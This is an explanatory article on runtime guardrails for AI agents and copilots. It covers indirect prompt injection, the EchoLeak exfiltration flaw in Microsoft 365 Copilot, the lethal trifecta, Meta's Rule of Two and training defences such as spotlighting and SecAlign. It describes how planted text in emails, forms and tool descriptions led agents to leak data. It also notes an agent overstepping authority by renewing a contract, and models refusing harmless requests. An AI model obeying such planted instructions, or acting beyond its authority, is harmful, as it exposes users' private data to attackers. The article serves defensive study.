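# Runtime guardrails for AI agents and copilots

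## How an AI agent works and how text it reads can redirect it

Runtime guardrails are checks and limits applied to an AI agent while it is working. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tools, reading their results and acting again until it finishes a task. A copilot is an agent or assistant inside workplace software, such as an email program or a word processor, and it usually acts with the user's access rights. Both read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as incoming emails, web pages and shared files. A sentence in that text can change what the agent does next, and the person who put it there needs no password or access to the agent. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Runtime guardrails are mainly meant to stop these attacks or limit the damage when they succeed.

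### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and predicts how it continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. The prediction depends only on the text in that window and what the model learned in training. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the software around it puts the earlier messages back into the window before each reply.

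An agent is a model plus a lot of ordinary software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts as one or more models, a memory and a set of tools. Some tools only fetch information, by searching the web or reading a file. Others change something, by sending an email, overwriting a document or running a command. The orchestrator is the program that connects these parts. It calls the model in a loop and carries out the model's requests.

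Suppose an employee asks a copilot to find the meeting date that a supplier has proposed and put it in the calendar. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The orchestrator fills the top of the context window with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. It adds the employee's request.
3. The model writes a plan: find the supplier's latest message, read it, create the calendar entry. (Some agents use one model to plan and another to act.)
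4. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a function, in this case a mailbox search. The model cannot open the mailbox. The orchestrator reads the request and runs the search.
5. The orchestrator pastes the tool result, here the text of the supplier's email, into the context window below everything else.
6. The model processes the whole window again and produces the next step, either another tool call or a final answer.

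Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the job is finished. The problem starts at step 5, when an email written by an outsider joins the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions and the employee's request. Step 6 depends on the whole sequence, so if the email contains a sentence addressed to the copilot, nothing in the loop as described stops that sentence from influencing the next tool call. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes many of the security weaknesses in language model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

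### Why labels do not settle which text to obey

Developers label the text that current models receive with role tags, special markers that show whether a block comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the authority each tag should carry. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information and never as instructions. But the tags are themselves tokens, and no separate mechanism uses them to disable instructions in the text they label. The model has learned in training how text under each tag usually continues, and this learned pattern competes with every other cue in the context window.

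Ye and colleagues measured how well the habit holds. They built probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to estimate which role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes couldn't identify the role from the writing itself. Then they ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probes gave the passages of model reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, and 83% when all tags were removed. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, which should have marked everything as the user's words, the probability was still 85%, because the style of the passages influenced the model more than the tags did.

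Attacks on agents also succeed more often when this confusion is greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send private data to someone who should not have it (exfiltration), the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. Probes need access to a model's internals, so this evidence is weaker for closed models, and newer models may well distinguish the roles better. Ye and colleagues urge caution in interpreting such improvements. A model may ignore a planted instruction because it recognizes the text as tool output or because the request resembles attacks from its training, and only the first kind of resistance carries over to new attacks.

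### The comparison with SQL injection

Ordinary software has had a similar problem for almost thirty years. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A careless program pastes a visitor's input, such as a username, into an SQL command, so a visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately, so the database never treats the username as a command, whatever it contains.

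The comparison with SQL injection is as old as the term "prompt injection". The programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation took over the translating model. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that the company had already reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May of that year. Willison (2025) credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term on 13 May 2022, in a post that asked whether "the equivalent of sql injection" was possible against services built on GPT-3.

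Willison at first hoped for the same fix, an interface that would accept instructions and data as separate parameters. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had such an interface, and that injections through its data field still worked. Four days after the first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the original post calling the two-parameter solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

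In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The post contrasts language models with databases, where an instruction is something the engine does and data is something it stores or uses in a query. Parameterised queries enforce this existing difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions over data, marking the data, and scanning for attacks all try to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

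In the post, David C prefers another old idea from security, the confused deputy, which is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". The post therefore recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, chiefly with conventional safeguards that limit what the system can do, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

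NIST, by contrast, describes the underlying flaw as similar to the one behind SQL injection. The two bodies don't really disagree about the cause, but David C worries that web developers who hear "injection" will expect the kind of fix they already know. That concern seems right, though the argument shows only that the architecture gives no guarantee, not that attacks must keep succeeding often. Training can greatly reduce their success rate, but it doesn't protect against every possible input, as a parameterised query does, and the attacker chooses the input.

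### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

NIST sorts these attacks partly by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, whose typed instructions override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate who never uses the tool hides a line of text in a CV, the model takes it as an instruction, and the candidate gets an interview.

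A jailbreak aims to get a model past the restrictions on what it may produce, for instance so that it will answer a dangerous question it would normally refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection. Under Willison's test, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. The categories overlap, since injected text can contain a jailbreak. Companies also use the term "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it by the presence of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which covers only the indirect kind, and compares it to phishing.

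The indirect form entered the research literature in 2023, when Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its system rules. For a chatbot with no tools, the result was mostly a wrong or strange answer. The same attack can do more damage through an agent that has access to a mailbox and a file store.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a workplace product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs it from the work of Aim Labs, the Aim Security research arm that discovered it. Copilot could read an employee's emails and any files the employee could open. An outsider could not query Copilot but could send the employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an ordinary work question, its answer could carry private data out of the organisation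 without the employee clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, any data in Copilot's context could be stolen.

Copilot had three defences at the time, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming content, a filter removed external links from answers, and a browser policy restricted the sites from which the Copilot window could load material. None of them limited what Copilot could retrieve while an outsider's email was in its context. Reddy and Gujral consider this a violation of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires.

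Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, which is rated critical, and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, although the theft happened only in a demonstration, using a product in wide use.

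Other such flaws in Copilot followed. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a command injection weakness that let an unauthorised outsider obtain information over a network, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another leak. Microsoft has fully mitigated both. In July 2026, Willison (2026) wrote about a flaw in Copilot for Word that let hidden instructions spread from one document to the next. Microsoft had had 144 days to work on it but still had no mitigation for the full class of attack.

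### Where a guardrail can act

Software or a person can intervene at several points in the loop. Kim and colleagues group the defences by treating tool results as a kind of input and tool calls as a kind of output, but for an agent it helps to keep all four separate.

- On input, a guardrail can screen the user's request and any attached files before they enter the context window.
- In the model, training can teach it to put trusted instructions first. Marking the untrusted parts of the window, as in Microsoft's technique of spotlighting, gives the model a further cue.
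- On tool calls, a check can sit between the model's request and the orchestrator's action. It sees which function the model wants to run and with what details, and it can allow the call, block it or ask the user. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, offers a real-time check at this point.
- On tool results, a guardrail can scan or clean what comes back from a website or mailbox before the model processes it.
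- On output, a filter can remove links, private data or unsafe code from an answer before it reaches the user's screen.
- In the surrounding system, access rights limit what the agent can reach, and a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) limits what it can damage. Network restrictions, tracking of where data came from, and logs belong here too.

In EchoLeak, the classifier checked incoming content, the link filter checked output, and the browser policy applied in the surrounding system. Most vendors now combine guardrails at several such points. OpenAI, for example, lists model training, automated monitoring, link checks, sandboxing and confirmation requests before consequential actions.

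Defenses differ in how much they depend on the model's behavior. Training works only if the model behaves as it learned to. Restricting access works even when an attacker has full control of the model, because the orchestrator cannot fetch a file it has no permission to open. The same restriction also blocks legitimate user requests that need the file.

### Measuring a guardrail

Three numbers measure most of what a guardrail does. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guardrail flags or blocks. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the guardrail on.

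A hypothetical test includes 100 attack attempts and 200 ordinary tasks, during which the agent reads 500 harmless emails and documents.

| Measure | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40 of 100 attempts (40%) | 5 of 100 attempts (5%) |
| False positive rate | not applicable | 15 of 500 harmless items (3%) |
| Utility | 170 of 200 tasks (85%) | 160 of 200 tasks (80%) |

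The guardrail stopped seven in eight of the attacks that used to work, but it also left ten tasks unfinished. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how people use the agent. These tasks involved two or three items each. In a task with twenty items, a 3% false positive rate means a 46% chance that the guardrail wrongly flags at least one, if its errors are independent. Likewise, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts.

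An attack success rate also depends on the attacks used. Ye and colleagues asked agents with access to a file of secrets to summarise a web page. They ran 100 attacks and counted one as successful only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Standard injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b (26%). Attacks the researchers designed to exploit role confusion succeeded 56 to 70% of the time on the same models. A developer who tested only standard injections would have thought most of these agents were nearly safe.

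Results since then have improved a great deal, but a perfect score needs to be interpreted with the same care. Willison reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs in the summer of 2026. It covered auto mode, a setting in the coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier decides whether actions may go ahead without the user's approval. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks of this kind would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the attempts came from 72 scenarios, and if those within a scenario tend to fail together, the upper limit is nearer 4%. In late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. It ended with hostile code running on the user's machine, but a strict count of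 prompt injections would exclude it because it did not depend on the model obeying planted instructions.

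## Listing what the agent can read and do, and removing what it does not need

The damage a successful attack does depends on what the agent can read and do, and the developer decides most of that before the agent runs. Protecting an agent therefore starts with listing every source of text that an outsider can influence and every agent action that could do harm.

Both lists tend to be longer than people expect. Hostile text can reach an agent through a company's own customer records as well as through email and web pages. In September 2025 Willison described a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that let hostile text in through a web form for sales enquiries, so the agent read it as an ordinary internal record. Payments and deletions are easy to spot on the list of actions. Ways of sending data out are harder to spot, because any tool that can load an image or produce a link may be able to do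 it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, and researchers showed that opening such a message could leak files.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, suggests asking whether anyone could reverse each action, whether anyone would notice it, and how far the agent could get before someone else had to agree. It distinguishes an agent's reach, which is everything it can access or affect, from its blast radius, which is the harm still possible once the controls are working. If an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply, the approval limits what the agent can send by that route. But the agent has still read the sensitive records, which may leak another way.

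### Sources, sinks and the customer service worker

The two lists become useful when a developer connects them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes this as source-sink analysis, a method from ordinary security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An agent that only summarises web pages has a source but almost no sinks, so a planted instruction may produce a bad summary but can do little else. If the same agent can also send email, the developer has to ask what would prevent an instruction on a web page from causing the agent to send a message.

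OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie, perhaps by claiming that a refund never arrived, and others will make threats. The company gives the worker rules but expects some deceptions to succeed, so its software also limits how much any customer can receive, even if the worker believes a lie. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would be subject to, and building those. It prefers this approach partly because it doubts that input filters can recognise well-written deception. ChatGPT has a control of this kind called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent elsewhere.

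The comparison between an agent and a worker is a good one, but a worker has reasons to behave that an agent lacks. In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief said that users should eventually trust the company's agent like a competent colleague. Willison (2025) replied in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, that a friend who abuses that trust faces social consequences and an AI system doesn't. An agent that serves thousands of customers at once also needs a cap on total refunds, because a cap on each refund limits only the loss per customer.

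Spending limits also don't catch everything a sensible employee would stop at. OpenAI's August guide describes a hypothetical invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it to avoid delaying invoices. The company permits payments to that vendor and the amount is within the limit, but nobody authorized the agent to enter into a contract. An employee would probably have asked first. The list of actions therefore needs to record what each action is for as well as any spending limit.

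### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the exercise to a rule of thumb that people can apply without drawing a diagram. An agent is open to data theft if it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails because there is nothing worth stealing, the attacker can't give the agent instructions, or the data can't be sent out.

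The post addressed people who assemble their own agents, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. A vendor can fix its own product, but it can't protect a user who combines one company's mailbox tool with another's web tool. Sometimes a single tool creates the same risk. GitHub's MCP server could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

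Taken strictly, the rule excludes many of the agents people most want, such as an assistant that reads a whole inbox and answers messages on its own, or a coding agent that holds passwords while browsing the web. Willison has since argued that the easiest part to remove is usually the agent's ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached users in June 2026, does roughly that by restricting outgoing network requests. A planted instruction can still distort an answer in this mode. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said the mode was meant for people at elevated risk and reduced some functionality.

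Blocking every route by which data can leave is difficult. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed traffic only to listed sites, but in January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that files could still leave through one of those sites.

Critics have attacked the rule as too absolute. *The Economist* argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should work like Victorian bridge builders, who compensated for unreliable iron by adding extra strength. Willison accepted this for reliability but not for security, because an attacker, unlike a flaw in iron, looks for the weakest point and, even with a 1% chance of success, will keep trying until something works.

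A more serious challenge came in August 2026, after the test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was more cautious, stating that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommending that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It also reported that the testers had tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models faced attacks built for it.

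Willison wanted independent confirmation, and the attack that Johann Rehberger reported later that month suggests this was reasonable. Willison's 2025 post also said that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with all three capabilities, which is often no longer true of the best current agents. It is still true that removing a capability gives a guarantee that a good test score cannot.

### The Agents Rule of Two

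Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) appeared on 31 October of that year. It borrows from the trifecta and from a rule that the Chromium browser project uses for code that handles untrustworthy input. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
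- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for instance by overwriting a file or making a payment. A new session starts with an empty context window, so planted text from the old one is gone. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta's rule allows it only with supervision, which means a person's approval or some other reliable check.

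Meta gives three hypothetical agents, each with a different property under restriction.

| Agent | Keeps | Restricts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | C | A person confirms bookings and payments; the agent opens only web addresses supplied by trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | A and C | B | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts, and the agent sees little private information |
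| Internal coding agent | B and C | A | The system filters material by author, and people review what it has wrongly excluded |

An agent may also change configuration partway through a task. It could browse the web with no access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains that access. The switch has to be one-way because the web text is still in the context window. Under Meta's definition of C, the agent should also lose the ability to alter those internal systems, since a planted instruction could otherwise cause it to make harmful changes.

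The two rules differ in practice when an attack causes harm without stealing data. Blue41, a company that sells agent monitoring, gives the example of an insurer's agent that reads claims and can approve payouts. Instructions hidden in a claim might lead the agent to approve a fraudulent payment without any private data leaving the company. The trifecta does not cover this case, but the Rule of Two does if the payout system counts as sensitive, because the agent reads outsiders' claims, has access to that system and can move money. Willison liked Meta's rule for this reason and called it the best practical advice then available.

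Willison then noticed that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A with C. An agent with that pair reads hostile text and can change things, so it may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds secrets. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only where nothing important is at stake, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

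That reply preserves the rule but makes it less simple. An A-and-C agent is now low-risk only if its developer has correctly judged that nothing within its reach matters, which is the judgement the inventory was meant to produce. Some harms also remain hard to classify. In another of Blue41's examples, a planted instruction makes the insurer's agent repeat a paid database lookup until the bill becomes very large and the provider cuts off legitimate claims. The trifecta doesn't cover this case, and the Rule of Two covers it only if "sensitive" is read broadly.

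Meta acknowledges that its rule does not address risks such as spam, ordinary agent mistakes and false information in answers, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. It also concedes that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as background work where stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Neither Meta nor Willison tested their rule by experiment. Both rely on the argument that an attack cannot succeed if a necessary step is missing.

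### Microsoft's invoice agent

In January 2026 Microsoft's Defender researchers illustrated the inventory with an agent in the finance department of Contoso, a fictional company. The agent runs whenever an email arrives at its invoice address, with no employee involved. It extracts the payment details, creates or updates a record in the customer database, and sends the sender a confirmation. It can also search a finance policy file to answer questions about payment terms, refunds and invoice handling.

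Microsoft describes an agent whose instructions confine it to invoices and basic finance questions. An outsider sends it what looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions, and the agent searches its files for unrelated sensitive information to include in the reply. Microsoft presents this scenario as realistic but gives no success rate. Its remedy is a check that blocks the search before it runs. An inventory of what the agent can read and do shows what would be at risk if the check missed the attack.

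| Part of the agent | What an outsider controls | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email (source) | All of the text, and when the agent starts | Planted instructions enter the context window |
| Finance policy file (source) | Nothing, if only trusted staff can edit it | A search brings internal information within reach of the reply |
| Customer database (action) | The details that the agent copies from the email | False payment details or overwritten records |
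| Reply email (action) | The address, and the contents if the agent obeys planted instructions | Private data leaves, or a false statement goes out in the company's name |

Once the agent has copied an outsider's words into a customer record, the database becomes a source too, because any other agent that reads the record also reads those words. The boundary between instructions and data is already weak. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that a triggered agent follows both its author's instructions and "instructions sent through the trigger payload", which is the information about the event that started the agent.

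Removing parts of the agent has quite different effects:

| Change | Risk that goes | Risk that remains | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the policy file | Leaks of the file | False records, and leaks of any customer data the agent can read | Answers to policy questions |
| Remove the database tool | False or overwritten records | Leaks of the policy file | Automatic invoice entry |
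| Remove the email tool | Leaks and false statements by email | False records | Confirmations and answers |
| Reply only to the original sender | Emails to third parties | Leaks to an attacker who is the sender | Very little |
| Forbid outside recipients | Leaks to outside addresses | False records | Nearly every useful reply |

The last two rows show why standard advice about email only partly helps here. In a February list of ten common mistakes in building agents, Microsoft (2026) warned about agents that choose recipients while running or send to external domains. Banning outside recipients is an excellent rule for most internal agents, but the invoice agent exists to answer people outside the company. Allowing it to reply only to the original sender would still let it email an attacker, because whoever writes to it chooses the reply address.

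Narrowing the contents works better than restricting the address. The agent needs the policy file only to answer suppliers' questions, so the company could upload a version containing only what suppliers may know, and a leak of it would do no harm. The database tool could create new draft records without permission to read or alter old ones, which would protect the bank details already on file. If the agent could send only a fixed confirmation message, an attacker could not put stolen data in it, but the agent could no longer answer questions.

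With a supplier-safe file and no access to existing records, the agent passes the trifecta test because it has no private data to leak. It still fails the Rule of Two because it reads untrusted email and writes to a customer database that the finance department relies on, so Meta would want someone to check the new records. That seems right, since the agent's job is to copy payment details from a stranger's email, and a forged invoice can work without hidden instructions. In OpenAI's version of the invoice task, an employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and the vendor record, and some equivalent check has to happen before payment.

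The company could also limit who can start the agent. Microsoft's guidance on autonomous agents recommends validating the senders of emails that trigger an agent. Accepting mail only from known suppliers would block most strangers, but it would also block new suppliers, and it would not stop an attacker who had taken over a known supplier's account.

### Whose access the agent uses

The principle of least privilege also applies to the permissions of each tool kept after the inventory. An agent that only needs to read a database should not be able to write to it. How far a developer can enforce this depends largely on whose identity the agent uses to request access.

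Some agents use their maker's credentials. Microsoft lists this as a mistake because every user of the agent then inherits the maker's permissions, so a junior employee may be able to reach data that would otherwise be off limits. Microsoft's tools for Copilot Studio agents now use the user's credentials by default and warn makers who change the setting. Event triggers, which start agents like the invoice agent automatically, could use only the maker's credentials, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*. A Microsoft notice that itelio reposted announced a public preview, from 30 July 2026, of triggers that use end-user credentials.

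A copilot that acts as its user avoids that problem, because users can't open files through it that they couldn't open themselves. But anyone who redirects the copilot can reach everything its user can open. Microsoft's Defender researchers illustrate this with an agent that summarises SharePoint documents under the signed-in user's identity. A malicious insider edits a shared document, and the agent then reads a confidential file that the insider has no right to see and tries to email it out. The user's permissions were correct and the agent stayed within them, but it had access to all the user's other documents when it only needed the one it was summarising. EchoLeak had the same problem.

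OpenAI's August guide therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from any employee's. Microsoft sells a product for this, Entra Agent ID. Under OpenAI's scheme, a request creates a task token that records who asked and what the task permits. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works only for a particular resource and action, and keeps the credential out of the model's context window. For the SharePoint agent, that could mean a few minutes' permission to read only the document under discussion. Logs would also show that the agent opened the file and on whose behalf, whereas if the agent used the employee's identity, the employee would appear to have opened it.

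If an agent has a separate identity with wider access than the person using it, that person can use the agent to get around their own limits. The system has to check both the agent's and the user's permissions. It also has to enforce them outside the model, with fixed rules like those used in operating systems and databases.

### Approved tools and forgotten agents

Approving a tool covers only what it did when someone reviewed it. Microsoft's incident response team describes a finance agent connected to an outside service that validates suppliers' bank details. The team that owned the agent approved the service without a separate security review. The service's maintainer later changed the tool's description, the text that tells a model when and how to use it, but not its name. The new description led the agent to share private invoice data when handling routine questions. The agent had permission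 to take every step. Microsoft reports that attackers used similar techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026.

Tool descriptions therefore belong on the list of sources, and Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to them as carefully as changes to the system prompt. It also advises administrators to keep a list of approved tool suppliers and to turn off the setting that gives an agent access to every tool on a connected server. OpenAI recommends recording an owner and an expected effect for each tool, and blocking any new function until that owner has reviewed it. It also recommends testing tools in combination, since a tool that reads sensitive data and a tool that sends messages may each look acceptable alone.

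Microsoft recommends "least agency, not just least privilege". An agent with few permissions can still do harm if it has too much freedom in using them, so the inventory should also mark which actions the agent may complete by itself.

An organization also needs a list of its agents. Microsoft found published agents that nobody had used for weeks but that anyone with access could still call, and others whose owners had left the company. Its example of a typical risky agent is a help desk assistant that a support worker connected to a company database and shared without requiring users to log in. That agent had more than half of the ten mistakes on Microsoft's list. Strict controls can make this worse if they get in the way of ordinary work. OpenAI warns that people then turn to tools that nobody is governing.

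## Marking untrusted content and training the model not to obey it

Even after developers remove an agent's unnecessary tools, it still has to read untrusted content. The invoice agent must open invoices, and a copilot that can't see its user's email is of little use. Developers therefore try to help the model tell whose text it is processing by marking the untrusted parts of the context window and training the model to treat them as information, not instructions. With both methods, the model still decides whether to obey that text.

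### Marking text in the prompt

The simplest mark is a delimiter, a string of characters that the orchestrator puts before and after untrusted content. The system prompt tells the model to treat anything between the two strings as material to work on, not as instructions to follow. Developers may also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text as a reminder, so that the model processes it last. Both measures are easy to add but offer weak protection. In May 2023, Willison showed that an injection could succeed without interfering with the delimiters.

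A delimiter also marks only the start and end of the untrusted text, so nothing near the middle of a long email shows that the words came from outside. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft addressed this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Spotlighting has three forms, and in each the system prompt explains the mark to the model.

- **Delimiting** puts special strings around the untrusted text.
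- **Datamarking** runs a marker through the whole text, for instance by replacing every space with an unusual character. "The meeting is on Tuesday" becomes "The^meeting^is^on^Tuesday".
- **Encoding** rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits but which a capable model can decode.

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on OpenAI's GPT models of the time, which had to summarise documents or answer questions about them while ignoring planted instructions. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time. The best forms of spotlighting brought that below 2% with little effect on the quality of the work. Delimiting was the weakest form and encoding the strongest. However, encoding a text in Base64 makes it a third longer, and weaker models make mistakes in decoding it, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most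 capable models. They also advised changing the marker at random, since an attacker who knows a fixed marker can imitate it.

Those numbers are from early 2024 and come from simple attacks. Later that year, Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich published *AgentDojo*, a test in which agents use tools for office work, banking and travel while reading content with planted instructions. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 58% of the time with no defence, 42% with delimiters and 28% when the orchestrator repeated the user's request. Repeating the request also helped the agent finish more of its legitimate tasks. None of these attacks adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences, including spotlighting, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

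Marking untrusted content is worth doing because it takes little effort, but a low attack success rate on fixed attacks is weak evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who has studied it. Its effectiveness also depends on training the model not to obey marked content.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed teaching models an explicit order of authority. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier output, and tool results. The model should follow lower-ranked instructions only if they are compatible with higher-ranked ones. For example, an assistant set up by its system prompt to work for a car dealership should switch to Spanish if the user asks, but it should ignore an instruction to forget about cars and reveal the system prompt.

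To train the model on compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to give the answer that the complete request would have received. For conflicting instructions, they added a lower-ranked instruction and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen it. They handled tool results the same way, using another model to write the planted instructions.

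The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks, which suggests the model learned something more general than a list of bad phrases. It also became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks.

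OpenAI later built the ranking into its *Model Spec*, the document that sets out how its models should behave, under the name "chain of command". Tool results have no authority by default. Training models to follow the ranking reliably proved difficult. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers explain that a model may fail a test of the hierarchy because the winning instruction was hard to carry out, and that a model can score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious. Their training set therefore uses easy tasks that a short program can grade, chosen so that blanket refusal fails. They trained GPT-5 Mini on it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, while an automated attacker kept producing new conflicts. Average robustness across 16 tests, some of them deliberately difficult, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, which still leaves about one failure in seventeen.

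### StruQ and SecAlign

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tried to get closer to the fix Willison originally wanted, an interface with separate fields for instructions and data. Their system, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), short for structured queries, has two parts. The first is ordinary software that assembles the prompt. It separates the fields with reserved marker tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The second is a model fine-tuned to follow only instructions in the instruction field. Chen and colleagues trained it on normal instruction-following examples, some with an extra instruction planted in the data field, which the correct answer always ignored.

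Only the marking works like a parameterised query. It guarantees where the untrusted content begins and ends, but the model has to learn not to obey that content. StruQ reduced the success rate of hand-written attacks to below 2%. However, an automated attack that used the model's internals to search for effective text succeeded 58% of the time against a Llama model with StruQ, compared with 97% without it.

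*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) changed the training objective. StruQ showed the model a good answer to imitate, and SecAlign also shows it a bad one. Each example contains a prompt with a planted instruction, an answer that does what the user asked, and an answer that follows the planted instruction. The training method, direct preference optimisation, measures how far the probability of each answer has moved from its value in a frozen earlier copy of the model.

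Suppose training raises the probability of the good answer from 40% to 60%, a factor of 1.5, and lowers that of the bad answer from 40% to 4%, a factor of 0.1. (Real answers are long, so their probabilities are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.) The training objective rewards a higher ratio between these two factors, here 15, so the model can improve by making the bad answer less likely as well as by making the good one more likely. The reward for increasing the ratio shrinks as the ratio grows, which limits how far training moves the model from its earlier behavior. Chen and colleagues reported attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks much more sophisticated than those in the training data, and the model remained about as useful as before.

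In 2025 Meta and the Berkeley group released *Meta SecAlign*, which applied an improved version of SecAlign to a much larger Llama model and gave untrusted content its own role, alongside the system and user roles. Meta SecAlign was also among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and it did not solve the problem.

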